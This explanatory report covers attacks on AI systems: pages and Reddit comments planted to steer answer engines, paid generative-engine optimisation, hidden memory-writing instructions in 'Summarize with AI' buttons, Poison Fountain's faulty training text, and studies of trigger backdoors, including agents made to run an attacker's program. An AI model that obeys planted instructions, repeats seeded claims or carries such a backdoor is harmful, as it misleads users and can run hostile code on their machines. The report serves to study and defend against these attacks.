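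Dellinger (2026) notes in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI* that DuckDuckGo relies on other companies' models. Most of those he lists are small, such as Claude 4.5 Haiku, GPT-5.4 nano and Mistral Small 3. Small models are cheap and fast, which suits a free search engine, but they tend to be worse at recognizing absurd stories. Using a small model may have contributed to DuckDuckGo's false answer, but Dellinger doesn't say which model wrote it. Google's and OpenAI's own products had also presented the fake hot-dog ranking as true.

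DuckDuckGo said Search Assist had been "deliberately tricked". The company corrected the result and planned further updates. It's unclear how many people saw the false answer.

The group wanted to corrupt what models learn in training, but this success came from retrieval. The group's size may also have mattered less than the WKNA49 article, since the answer cited that article and Germain had succeeded with one page and no followers.

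### A disease that doesn't exist

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented an eye condition called bixonimania to show her students where chatbots get their information. In early 2024 her team published two blog posts and two preprints (research papers released before peer review) about it. The supposed lead author's name translates as "lying loser". The papers thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise, and at least one stated that it was entirely made up.

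According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, which draws on a report in Nature, by April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot was describing bixonimania as "an intriguing and relatively rare condition". Gemini was attributing it to too much blue light, and ChatGPT was telling users whether their symptoms fitted. Some of these answers were responses to questions that named the disease, and others to questions about discoloured eyelids and blue light.

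Chatbots were less likely to mention bixonimania to a patient who described only sore, pink eyelids. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström says that the chatbots first suggested real conditions such as conjunctivitis and allergies. They suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled those out and mentioned spending a lot of time in front of a screen. Here too, the planted pages had the most influence when the chatbots had few other explanations to offer.

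Osmanovic Thunström designed the hoax to show how text gets into training data through Common Crawl, the public archive of web pages. But retrieval is the simpler explanation for the April answers, because Copilot was part of a search engine and the first posts had appeared at most a few months earlier. She doesn't describe a test with web search switched off, which could have shown whether any of the models had learned about the disease in training.

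Human readers also missed the hoax. According to *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease*, three researchers in India cited the preprints as genuine in Cureus, a peer-reviewed journal, which later retracted their paper. Osmanovic Thunström believes the citation made the disease look more credible to chatbots. The preprint server has taken down both her papers, but that wouldn't remove claims other authors had already copied.

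### Thirteen words on Reddit

AI companies already use Reddit heavily, so a prankster who comments there doesn't depend on a search engine finding their own website. Columbia Journalism Review reports that Google agreed in 2024 to pay Reddit $60 million a year for its content, and that OpenAI made a similar deal worth an estimated $70 million.

Zhang and colleagues at Cornell Tech tested whether a single comment could steer deep-research agents, which are answer engines that run many searches and write a long report. They thought it unethical to post false material on the live web, so they placed their own software between the agents and a search engine. When a chosen page came up in the real search results, the software added a short sentence to it recommending an invented product or company.

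The researchers put 176 questions on 11 topics to three openly available agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, all using the model GPT-4o-mini. The questions on each topic were mostly different wordings of the same request, and the agents often retrieved the same pages. OmniThink retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 versions of a question comparing two vacuum cleaners. For each topic, the researchers planted a sentence of about 13 words on the user-written page that each agent had retrieved most often.

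The overall chance that a report names the product is

P(named) = P(page comes up) × P(named when the page comes up)

and the results were:

| Agent | Page came up | Product named when it did | Product named overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 61% | 51% | 31% |
| STORM | 76% | 49% | 37% |
| OmniThink | 57% | 38% | 22% |

The planted sentence typically made up 0.1 to 3 per cent of the text an agent received. In one example, Co-STORM's answer to a question about Mexican restaurants near Austin described an invented one as "highly recommended".

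The results depended heavily on the subject. When the page with the planted text came up, STORM always named a fake roadside-assistance company but never a fake cryptocurrency. The researchers suggest that the model was less likely to treat an unknown currency as credible. For questions about weight-loss supplements, the planted text never came up, probably because the agents mostly found health authorities and similar sources.

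The 13-word test somewhat favours the attacker because it put the planted words directly into the snippet. A real snippet shows only a small part of a page, so it would often leave out a new comment at the bottom of a long discussion. In a more realistic version, the researchers added about 130 words to the end of complete Reddit threads and targeted three pages for each topic. The agents named the product in 30 to 53 per cent of the reports for which a targeted page came up, and in 18 to 31 per cent of all reports. These rates are still high, but the researchers had chosen the pages using the agents' search records, and they didn't test how long Reddit's moderators would leave such a comment up. GPT-4o-mini was also an old, small model by 2026, and a newer one might name the product less often.

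Zhang and colleagues did not attack ChatGPT or Google's AI search, although 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* presented the study as a finding about tools like these. They did check which pages two commercial agents cited for the same 176 questions. Sites whose users write the content made up 12.1 per cent of the citations in Gemini Deep Research's reports and 0.4 per cent (three of 748) in OpenAI Deep Research's. Gemini therefore looks much more exposed to this kind of attack, although an agent may also read pages that it doesn't cite.

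In the same article, Triedman said that many models use similarity to the question as a stand-in for accuracy. The experiment only partly supports him. OmniThink, which selects passages by similarity, resisted the attack best, apparently because the planted text sometimes scored too low to be selected. A similarity test doesn't check whether a passage is true, but it rejects some text that a less selective system would have passed to the model.

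Some obvious defences failed. Software that looks for garbled text didn't catch the planted sentences, because they were more fluent than ordinary Reddit comments. Comparing the finished reports with clean ones didn't help either, since only a sentence or so had changed. Blocking Reddit and similar sites stops the attack. Zhang and colleagues say that this makes the reports worse, although their automatic quality score fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. They argue that the score doesn't measure the value of first-hand experience, which is plausible for a question about restaurants but less so for one about medicines.

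### Selling a place in the answer

Companies that want to appear in AI answers pay for generative engine optimisation (GEO), which adapts older methods of getting websites to the top of search results. Some of this work is harmless, such as writing clear and accurate product descriptions, which are easier for answer engines to use. Practitioners call this "white hat" work and use "black hat" for work that relies on deception.

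China's state broadcaster, CCTV, exposed deceptive generative engine optimisation (GEO) on 15 March 2026 in its annual consumer-rights programme. In *生成式引擎优化（GEO）是什么*, an investigation for the newspaper National Business Daily, Song and Wang (2026) describe how suppliers flood small websites and social-media accounts with promotional articles, which cost as little as a dozen or so yuan each, and support them with fake reports, fake experts and fake rankings. A company may have paid about 2,000 yuan for its brand's place in an AI answer.

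Beijing Youth Daily's *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026) lists some of the results. AI services recommended a smart wristband that didn't exist, and fake reviews influenced which coffee machine people chose. One supplier invented an expert and presented them as a doctor at a leading hospital. Three months after the broadcast, the newspaper found that the trade had continued and that the publicity had made it better known. Suppliers now described the same service as improving the "accuracy" with which AI models understood a brand.

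The usual evidence that a campaign worked is weak. According to Wang Dingtao, who works for a Beijing industry association, suppliers ask the chatbots about a type of product before and after the campaign, and count the job as done if the brand appears only afterwards. But a chatbot can give different answers to the same question, so the brand might have appeared by chance. A fair test would repeat the question many times and do the same for a similar brand that nobody was promoting. The wristband is much better evidence because the product doesn't exist, so its merits can't explain why it appeared in the answer.

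Lian Yunbo, of a Chinese government research institute, told Beijing Youth Daily that people should first ask whether a problem arose during the model's training or when it retrieved information. He compared most of these campaigns to giving the AI a doctored reference library. If enough articles repeat a claim in a tidy format, a model can treat the claim as a consensus, even if one supplier wrote them all.

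Western companies do similar things. Germain found AI answers about a medical product that drew on a fake study the product's maker had put online. He also recalled research in which ChatGPT was asked for the best product of some kind and, in about 44 per cent of cases, cited a company's ranking of itself as number one.

Companies also target the forums that answer engines cite. In June 2026 the moderators of r/biohackers, a Reddit group about supplements and longevity, banned new posts on peptides and hormone replacement therapy. 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* reports that the moderators said sellers were using the group to influence AI answers. In one suspected case, an apparently ordinary user asked for advice about cholesterol, posted screenshots from an app, and added a link to the app after others had replied. The moderators have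 good reason to be suspicious, but forums had hidden advertising long before chatbots, and a post like this could be aimed only at human readers.

After the ban, Zhang and colleagues used their simulation to estimate the risk from this sort of campaign. They asked Co-STORM 460 questions about supplements and planted a page recommending an invented compound. The compound appeared in 46 of the reports, or 10 per cent. The page came up in only about a fifth of cases, but when it did, Co-STORM mentioned the compound nearly half the time.

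### Buttons that write to an assistant's memory

Some companies have tried to make their influence last longer than one answer. Microsoft (2026) reported in February that businesses were hiding instructions in "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. Clicking the button opens the user's own assistant with a prefilled request to summarize the page and remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant complies, it saves this among the user's preferences and can draw on it in later conversations.

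Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers examined AI-related links in email traffic and found 50 different requests of this kind from 31 companies, in fields including health, finance and legal services. All were real businesses, and one sold security products. Some of the requests contained whole passages of marketing copy for the assistant to memorise. Free tools for making the buttons were already available, which probably explains how the idea spread so quickly.

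The wording of the requests leaves little doubt about the companies' intentions, but there is much less evidence that the requests worked. Microsoft doesn't say how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the instruction or whether any recommendations changed. Its story of a finance chief who signs an expensive contract on a manipulated assistant's advice is hypothetical. The company says success varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce several behaviours reported in its own assistant, Copilot. Microsoft sells software that can search for such links, so it gains from public concern about them, but as the maker of Copilot it also has reason to play down the danger.

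The method is similar to a security researcher's earlier demonstration, in which hidden instructions in a shared document made ChatGPT save false facts about a user, but these companies were using the idea on real customers. Microsoft also points out that some of the companies' websites have comment sections, so an assistant that trusts the whole site may also trust whatever a stranger writes there, a risk the companies may not have considered.

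### Where does marketing end and poisoning begin?

Robbie Ford, a media researcher at Monash University, told AdNews that r/poisonai was doing much the same thing as brands that optimise for AI answers. He thinks people call it poisoning or a brand campaign depending on which side they are on. He is right that the mechanism is much the same, so any distinction between the two has to be based on something else.

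A company that invents a doctor is lying, while one that calls its own accounting software the best is only boasting, but an answer engine can make the boast more misleading. Somebody who reads the ranking on the company's website can see who wrote it and discount it. If the answer engine repeats the ranking without naming the source, the user can't tell that the company ranked itself. Germain considers this missing context the main difference from ordinary search results. Some of the blame therefore belongs to the operator, which could reduce the harm by attributing the ranking to the company in the answer itself. Operators may soon have a legal reason to take more care, since 404 Media notes that a German court has ruled that Google can be liable for what its AI Overviews tell people.

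Reddit told AdNews that it had taken no action against r/poisonai "because it is clearly satire" and so wouldn't generally count as misleading under its current policy. This defence works for human readers, since nobody is likely to believe in a 205-year-old vice-president. But the group writes jokes for software to treat as fact, so a test based on human readers is the wrong one. Reddit's answer also covers only posts on Reddit, and the article that DuckDuckGo cited was on another site, where it looked like news. A label wouldn't solve the problem either. Germain wrote that his article was not satire, and the chatbots had no reliable way to tell that this was also untrue.

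The earlier definition of poisoning as planting text in a store the system keeps gives a clearer answer, but it doesn't depend on how blameworthy the act is. Most people would think the articles about the imaginary wristband are worse than a request to remember an honest company as a trusted source. Under this definition, though, the articles are only seeding, because they sit on the open web, while the request is an attempt at poisoning, because it is meant to change what the assistant has stored.

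### Planted pages and planted memories

The five questions bring out the difference between these two methods:

| Question | Planted page | Planted memory |
|---|---|---|
| Learned parameters changed? | No sign of it | No, but the assistant keeps a note |
| Trigger? | No, the effect depends on the subject | No, it depends on the user and the subject |
| Output chosen? | The claim, but not the exact wording | A preference for one company |
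| Normal otherwise? | Yes | Yes |
| Effect outlasts removal? | Not unless other pages have copied it | Yes, until the user deletes the note |

A planted page can affect anyone who asks the right question, but only when it appears in the search results. A planted memory affects one person, and it stays saved even if the company takes down the button and the article behind it. Most assistants let users inspect and delete saved memories, though few people would think to look for a preference they don't remember expressing.

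The planted memory comes closer to a backdoor in that two people can ask the same question and get different answers because one of them clicked a button weeks earlier. An operator who tested the assistant from a new account would find nothing wrong. But the attacker doesn't add a pattern to anyone's question, and the user's account would be a poor trigger because it accompanies every question that user asks.

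Someone could in principle plant a note that took effect only when a rare phrase appeared, which would amount to a backdoor for one user without changing the model's weights. None of the examples Microsoft published did this. A company that wants customers has no use for a secret phrase, because it wants the assistant to recommend it whenever the subject comes up.

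## Campaigns to corrupt the text that crawlers collect

Poison Fountain is a web service that generates faulty computer code and false text for crawlers, the programs that copy web pages for search engines and AI companies. Anonymous people who say they work in the AI industry launched it in January 2026, hoping that companies would train on its pages and end up with worse models. A few of the pages have reached a public archive that many developers use, but nobody has measured an effect on any model. The campaign draws on an experiment in which 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor, although those documents worked very differently.

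### What Poison Fountain serves

Poison Fountain's founders say on their website that machine intelligence threatens the human species and that "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems" (Landymore, *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, 2026). An unnamed member told The Register, a technology news site, that nobody can stop a technology that has already spread worldwide, and that "What's left is weapons". The member also said the group's members work for major US AI companies, but nobody has confirmed this.

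The service works like this:

1. A website owner adds links that visitors can't see but a crawler can follow.
2. When a crawler requests one of the linked pages, the owner's server passes the request to Poison Fountain.
3. Poison Fountain generates a new page of code or prose, and the owner's server returns it as if it were part of the site.

A reader posted a sample in *Poison Fountain*, a Hacker News discussion started by atomic128. The code is supposed to work out how large the Earth looks from a satellite 552 km up. The correct formula for the angle between the Earth's centre and its edge is

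angle = arcsin(R / (R + h))

where R is the Earth's radius, about 6,371 km, and h is the satellite's height. This gives 67 degrees. The poisoned version sets R at 7,381 km and subtracts the height instead of adding it, so it asks for the angle whose sine is 7,381/6,829, or 1.08. No angle has a sine above 1, and the program stops with an error. Somebody skimming the code could easily miss both mistakes, but anyone who ran it would know at once that something was wrong.

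Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, collected 2,000 of the service's responses in August 2026 and checked 322 by hand. They found errors in 68 per cent of those they checked, including broken logic, misused commands and invented facts. One otherwise ordinary baseball report was about the "Fort Worth Astros", a team that doesn't exist. The reviewers found no errors in the other 32 per cent, so a model trained on these pages would also get a fair amount of sound material.

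### Few signs of adoption

Nobody has published a count of the websites taking part. Programmers outside the project have made it easier to join. Miasma, a free program that traps crawlers, sends them Poison Fountain's text by default, and *Discourse Poison Fountain* is a plugin that does the same for online forums. The plugin also lists the poisoned pages in the site's robots.txt, a file that tells crawlers which pages to avoid, so crawlers that obey it don't collect the poisoned text. Miasma's developer advises users to list their poisoned pages there too.

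Zhang and colleagues also searched 931,640 posts from 25 Reddit communities that support, oppose or discuss AI. Among posts about taking action against AI, 64 named Poison Fountain and 465 named Nightshade, the artists' tool. Poison Fountain has its own Reddit group, but its developer wrote more than half of the posts there. The campaign looks small and heavily dependent on one person, although a search of Reddit would miss website owners who joined without announcing it.

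The researchers then looked for the output in Common Crawl, the public archive of web pages. In its six monthly crawls from January to June 2026, they found 14 pages from Poison Fountain, all from the project's own address. Each crawl collected roughly 2 billion pages, so about one page in 850 million came from Poison Fountain. The archive had no record of the one independent Poison Fountain site they identified. AI companies' own crawlers may have collected far more, but the companies don't publish what they store.

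### Traps that waste a crawler's time

Crawler traps are older than Poison Fountain and have a more modest purpose, which is to waste a crawler's time and bandwidth. A trap generates an endless series of pages, each linking to several more. Many website owners resent paying for the traffic when AI companies repeatedly copy the same pages.

Nepenthes, which a developer released in January 2025, generates its text with a Markov chain. It counts which words follow which in real text, then writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next word. The result sounds plausible for a few words at a time. One page included the phrase "the Red Sox against the Dutch". Nepenthes also sends its pages slowly to keep the crawler waiting. Iocaine, released the same month, produces titles and links with no article.

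Zhang and colleagues ran a crawler against their own copy of Iocaine and against an ordinary site with pages of similar size. The crawler finished the ordinary site after 395 requests. In the Iocaine trap, each request turned up an average of 4.37 new addresses, so the list of pages still to visit grew by more than three per request. When the researchers stopped the crawler after 1,500 requests, it had about 5,000 pages left to visit.

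Commercial crawlers request fabricated pages in huge numbers. *Feeding the Crawlers* (Silvers, 2026) describes a website that Silvers built for an invented company, with tens of billions of possible pages and no limit on traffic. The site served a billion requests in five months. OpenAI's GPTBot made about 151 million of them, Anthropic's ClaudeBot 63 million, and a crawler that Silvers attributes to the Chinese company Alibaba 248 million.

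Wasting a crawler's resources also uses up the site owner's. Traffic to Silvers' site peaked at 1,500 requests a second, Alibaba's crawler overwhelmed the server at one point, and he relied on donated computing. Slow traps such as Nepenthes avoid some of this load. Publishing so many pages may even make it harder to damage models, because a company that finds 100 million pages from one unknown business can discard them all at once.

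### From a web page to a training set

Before a model can learn from a poisoned page, the page has to get through several steps. The order varies between developers, but a typical process is:

1. **Crawling.** A crawler finds the page and copies it, unless robots.txt or the company's own blocklist keeps it away.
2. **Extraction.** Software removes menus, links and formatting and keeps the main text. Iocaine's pages have no article for it to keep.
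3. **Language identification.** Software discards pages in unwanted languages. This rarely catches nonsense made of real English words.
4. **Quality filtering.** Simple rules check the length of the page, how repetitive it is, and so on. Some developers add a classifier trained to recognise good pages.
5. **Deduplication.** Software removes near-copies. One home-made trap showed the same few pages at many addresses, so its 179 captures contained only 55 distinct documents. Poison Fountain loses almost nothing here, because it writes a new page for every request.

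Zhang and colleagues rebuilt three public versions of this process, which other researchers had used to make the training sets FineWeb, C4 and DCLM. They measured how much of each kind of text survived:

| Text | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain prose | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Nepenthes, trained on web text | 6.7% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Iocaine | 0.0% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| Unfiltered pages from Common Crawl | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
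| Real technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |

Poison Fountain's prose passed the FineWeb and C4 filters more often than ordinary web pages did, but only 28 per cent of the ordinary pages were in English. If all the ordinary pages that passed were in English, about 31 per cent of English pages passed FineWeb's filters and 54 per cent passed C4's. By that estimate, Poison Fountain's prose passed FineWeb's filters noticeably less often than ordinary English pages did, and C4's about as often.

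Most of the prose that the filters removed failed a rule that the great majority of words must contain a letter. Much of Poison Fountain's prose imitates technical documentation, which is full of numbers and symbols, and the same rule removed an even larger share of real technical documentation. None of the filters removed the prose for being false. Formatting mattered just as much for the traps. When the researchers rebuilt the home-made trap, between 16 and 92 per cent of its pages survived FineWeb's filters, depending only on whether paragraphs ended with a full stop.

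Poison Fountain's code survived filtering much better. The filters for StarCoder2, a family of models that write code, kept 93.6 per cent of it, compared with 95.0 per cent of real code from GitHub, where programmers share their work. But StarCoder2's developers took their code from GitHub, not from web pages, so the result applies only if somebody uploads the poison to GitHub. The researchers didn't test the code in the three processes for web text, where it would go if a crawler collected it.

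At least one trap page has ended up in a training dataset. Zhang and colleagues searched more than 443 million FineWeb documents and found a single page from Nepenthes. The language filter had rated it as English with 98.5 per cent confidence. Common Crawl had captured 36 Nepenthes pages in the two crawls they searched. FineWeb's data stopped in June 2025, so it can't contain anything from Poison Fountain.

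An attacker could also put text on other people's websites. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a planted comment would reach a training set. They took pages from Common Crawl, replaced real comments with their own text in the archived copies, and ran them through the filters:

P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment extracted) × P(page passes the filters)

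This came to 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13 per cent. At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned ones into the data. But that total includes pages with nowhere to comment, which an attacker would skip. Among pages with comments, about 6,300 would be enough if the crawler visited them all and no moderator deleted anything. The same team found that advertisements don't work, because their text doesn't appear in the part of the page that crawlers save.

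An older method avoids most of these steps. The attacker buys lapsed domains that some datasets still list, and so doesn't have to attract a crawler. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues studied this method in 2023. According to Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, it would have given control of 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M, a set of some 400 million pictures. Zhang and colleagues put the cost for that share, about 40,000 pictures, at around $60.

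### Would the companies notice?

Most critics in the Hacker News discussion thought AI companies would filter out the poison easily. They said large companies have departments for data quality and test whether new data improves a model before using it. One said that statistical measures of how predictable a text is would identify the pages, and that a small language model could also check whether they made sense. Another said the campaigners were giving the companies free examples for improving their filters.

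Zhang and colleagues' results contradict some of this. Poison Fountain's prose was more predictable than ordinary web text, so a filter that removed surprising text would tend to keep it. Zhang and colleagues also gave six language models the same instructions as their human reviewers. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models' agreement with the reviewers ranged from 0.16 to 0.57, while the reviewers' agreement with each other was 0.92.

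Even so, the critics are probably right about the largest companies. A company doesn't need to find the mistake in each page if it can recognise where the page came from. It could block the project's address, or request thousands of samples and train a detector on them, as LightShed did with Nightshade. It could also run code before training on it, though much useful code on the web won't run by itself either. Several critics noted that models now improve at programming largely through later training that rewards working programs, which should correct some errors learned in pretraining.

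Relays such as Miasma put the poisoned text on many different domains, so blocking one address isn't enough. julianoliver, who runs a similar service, has asked people to donate unused domains to make the service harder to blacklist. On filtering, one commenter replied that a rat able to reject every poison without error would starve, presumably because it would also refuse good food. DCLM's process removed 99.9 per cent of Poison Fountain's prose, but also 99.8 per cent of the real documentation. A company with plenty of data may accept that loss, but it would still have to replace what it threw away.

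### Arguments about sabotage

Other critics worry about what would happen if the campaign succeeded. Some in the Hacker News discussion said the poisoning would only make models less safe, and one asked what would happen if a person died after following a poisoned model's medical advice. Supporters replied that nobody should rely on a chatbot for medical advice, and that a loss of trust "cannot come soon enough". One supporter argued that even a temporary setback would give people more time to stop AI altogether.

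A stronger objection, from TechRadar, is that the systems used in hospitals, banks and government agencies often learn from narrower datasets with fewer checks, which makes them easier to poison than ChatGPT. If the best-funded companies can filter out the faulty pages and smaller developers can't, the campaign will mostly hurt people it wasn't aimed at. It could also strengthen the companies it opposes, which already hold large collections of older, cleaner data.

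An essay published by Stuff (2026) defends data poisoning as a modern form of sabotage and civil disobedience, in the tradition of hotel workers who put salt in sugar bowls during labour disputes. The comparison is a good one, but it also illustrates the objection to poisoning, since the salt harms the hotel's guests. The essay also mentions Rosa Parks, who is a less convincing precedent because she broke the law openly and accepted arrest. Poison Fountain's founders are anonymous, and their method works only if companies don't notice it.

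Website owners also take a risk, because they agree to publish whatever somebody else's server sends them. Miasma's developer warns that he can't guarantee this content is safe.

### The 250-document experiment

The campaign claims on its website that small quantities of poison can significantly damage a language model. The research behind this claim is *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), by a team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere.

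The team trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (weights). Each model got about 20 tokens of ordinary text per parameter, a common rule for efficient training, so the largest had over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. For the two smallest sizes, they also tried half and double that amount. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random points in the training data and trained three models for each combination, 72 in total.

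Each poisoned document contained a short extract from a real text, then a fixed trigger string, then several hundred random tokens. The attack aimed to make models write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. The researchers measured the gibberish by its perplexity, which is higher when text is harder to predict. A rise of 50 meant the text was visibly broken. With 250 poisoned documents, adding the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, while the models wrote normally without it. The attack failed with 100 documents.

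The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so their share of the largest model's training data was

(250 × 1,680) / (20 × 13 billion) = 420,000 / 260 billion

or about 0.00016 per cent. For the smallest model it was 0.0035 per cent. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker needed a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models much harder to poison. In these experiments the number of documents mattered and the percentage hardly did. The team found the same pattern when they made a model switch from English to German, and when they planted a backdoor during fine-tuning.

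The headline of Nolan's *A small amount of bad data can ‘poison’ even the largest AI* (2025) is broader than the experiment supports. The largest commercial models have far more than 13 billion parameters, and nobody has tested whether 250 documents would still be enough. Gibberish is easy to teach, and a more complicated behaviour might take more examples. Souly and colleagues put the documents into the training data themselves. They didn't test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a model into a chatbot, though they found that more pretraining on clean text gradually weakened the German backdoor.

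### Why faulty code is different

Poison Fountain's pages compete with plenty of other text on the same subjects, as the Pravda network's articles about Ukraine do. Souly and colleagues' trigger had no such competition. The pages also contain thousands of different lessons instead of one. A reader of the Hacker News discussion noticed this in the first week and asked how text that changes every time could achieve any specific objective.

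A simplified calculation shows how much it matters. A language model learns to predict what usually comes next, so if pages disagree about a fact,

P(wrong answer) ≈ wrong pages / (wrong pages + right pages)

If 100,000 pages give the Earth's radius correctly and 250 give it as 7,381 km, the chance of the wrong answer is 250/100,250, or about 0.25 per cent. Doubling the clean data roughly halves it. Poison Fountain would be even less effective, because its next page about satellites might use a different wrong number. If a trigger appears only in the 250 poisoned documents, the chance of the poisoned response to it is 250/250, however much clean text the developer adds.

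The same thing happened in the earlier example of cats, dogs and white squares, where photographs without a square did not change the weight for the square. The calculation doesn't account for how many examples a model needs before it learns anything, which is presumably why 100 documents were too few.

Faulty code could still make a model worse at programming if it made up a large enough percentage of the training data. One per cent of the 260 billion tokens in Souly and colleagues' largest training set would be about 1.5 million pages of the length they used, and Common Crawl is known to contain 14 pages from Poison Fountain.

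### What later experiments add

Two teams have since tested whether poison from pretraining survives later training, with results that point in different directions.

Graf and colleagues trained models to favour one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, without using a trigger. The bias was clear after pretraining, but ordinary chatbot training removed most of it, and more of it in larger models. The smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40 per cent of the effect, while one with 709 million kept under 15 per cent.

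Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a backdoor that became stronger in larger models. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1 per cent of them poisoned, and then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that carry out commands on a computer. When a trigger appeared, the agent was meant to download and run a program chosen by the attacker. One trigger was a file path containing a particular company's name, which could appear on that company's computers without further action by the attacker.

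With this trigger, the largest model ran the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7 per cent of the test requests. That is less reliable than it sounds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)³²

which reaches 92.7 per cent when p is only about 8 per cent. (The average would be higher if some requests worked much better than others.) With a rare string as the trigger, the figure for 32 attempts was 10.5 per cent. Still, an agent that runs a stranger's program one time in twelve is dangerous, and the poisoned models almost never did so without the trigger.

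The dose was also far larger than in the 250-document experiment, at 100 million tokens compared with 420,000. Hu and colleagues tried doses as small as 0.0005 per cent, or 500,000 tokens, which is close to what Souly and colleagues used. At that dose, the attack on the largest model still worked some of the time.

The difference between the two teams' results fits the earlier calculation, since plenty of ordinary text discusses Boeing and Airbus while almost none connects a file path with an attacker's program. But the teams also used different models and training methods, so other explanations are possible. Clean training can also remove a triggered backdoor. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), researchers planted one during fine-tuning that made models answer harmful requests, and a later round of training on people's preferences switched it off. That round covered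 refusing harmful requests, so it directly addressed the planted behaviour. Hu and colleagues' models had similar safety training, but it had little to do with running commands.

### Could Poison Fountain plant a backdoor?

Nobody has shown that Poison Fountain or a crawler trap has changed a model's weights. Neither uses a trigger or lets anyone choose what a model will say. If the faulty code worked as intended, it would be an availability attack, which makes a model generally worse, and the developer would see the decline in routine programming tests. The models in the 250-document experiment meet all the conditions for a backdoor except possibly persistence, because nobody tested how long they would keep producing gibberish.

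Poison Fountain's pages could be hard to remove. The service generates them only when a crawler requests them, so shutting it down would stop new pages but leave every archived copy. Each page is also different, so a developer who finds one can't find the others by searching for the same text. Zhang and colleagues had to identify them by the URLs where Common Crawl had found them.

The service's design would make a real backdoor easier to attempt than its present output suggests. Participating websites pass on whatever the central server sends, and the developer released 11 versions between February and June 2026 without the website owners having to do anything. Whoever controls the server could replace the varied mistakes with one repeated trigger and response, and every participating site would serve it. There is no sign that anyone has done this, but the owners would have no easy way to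 tell.
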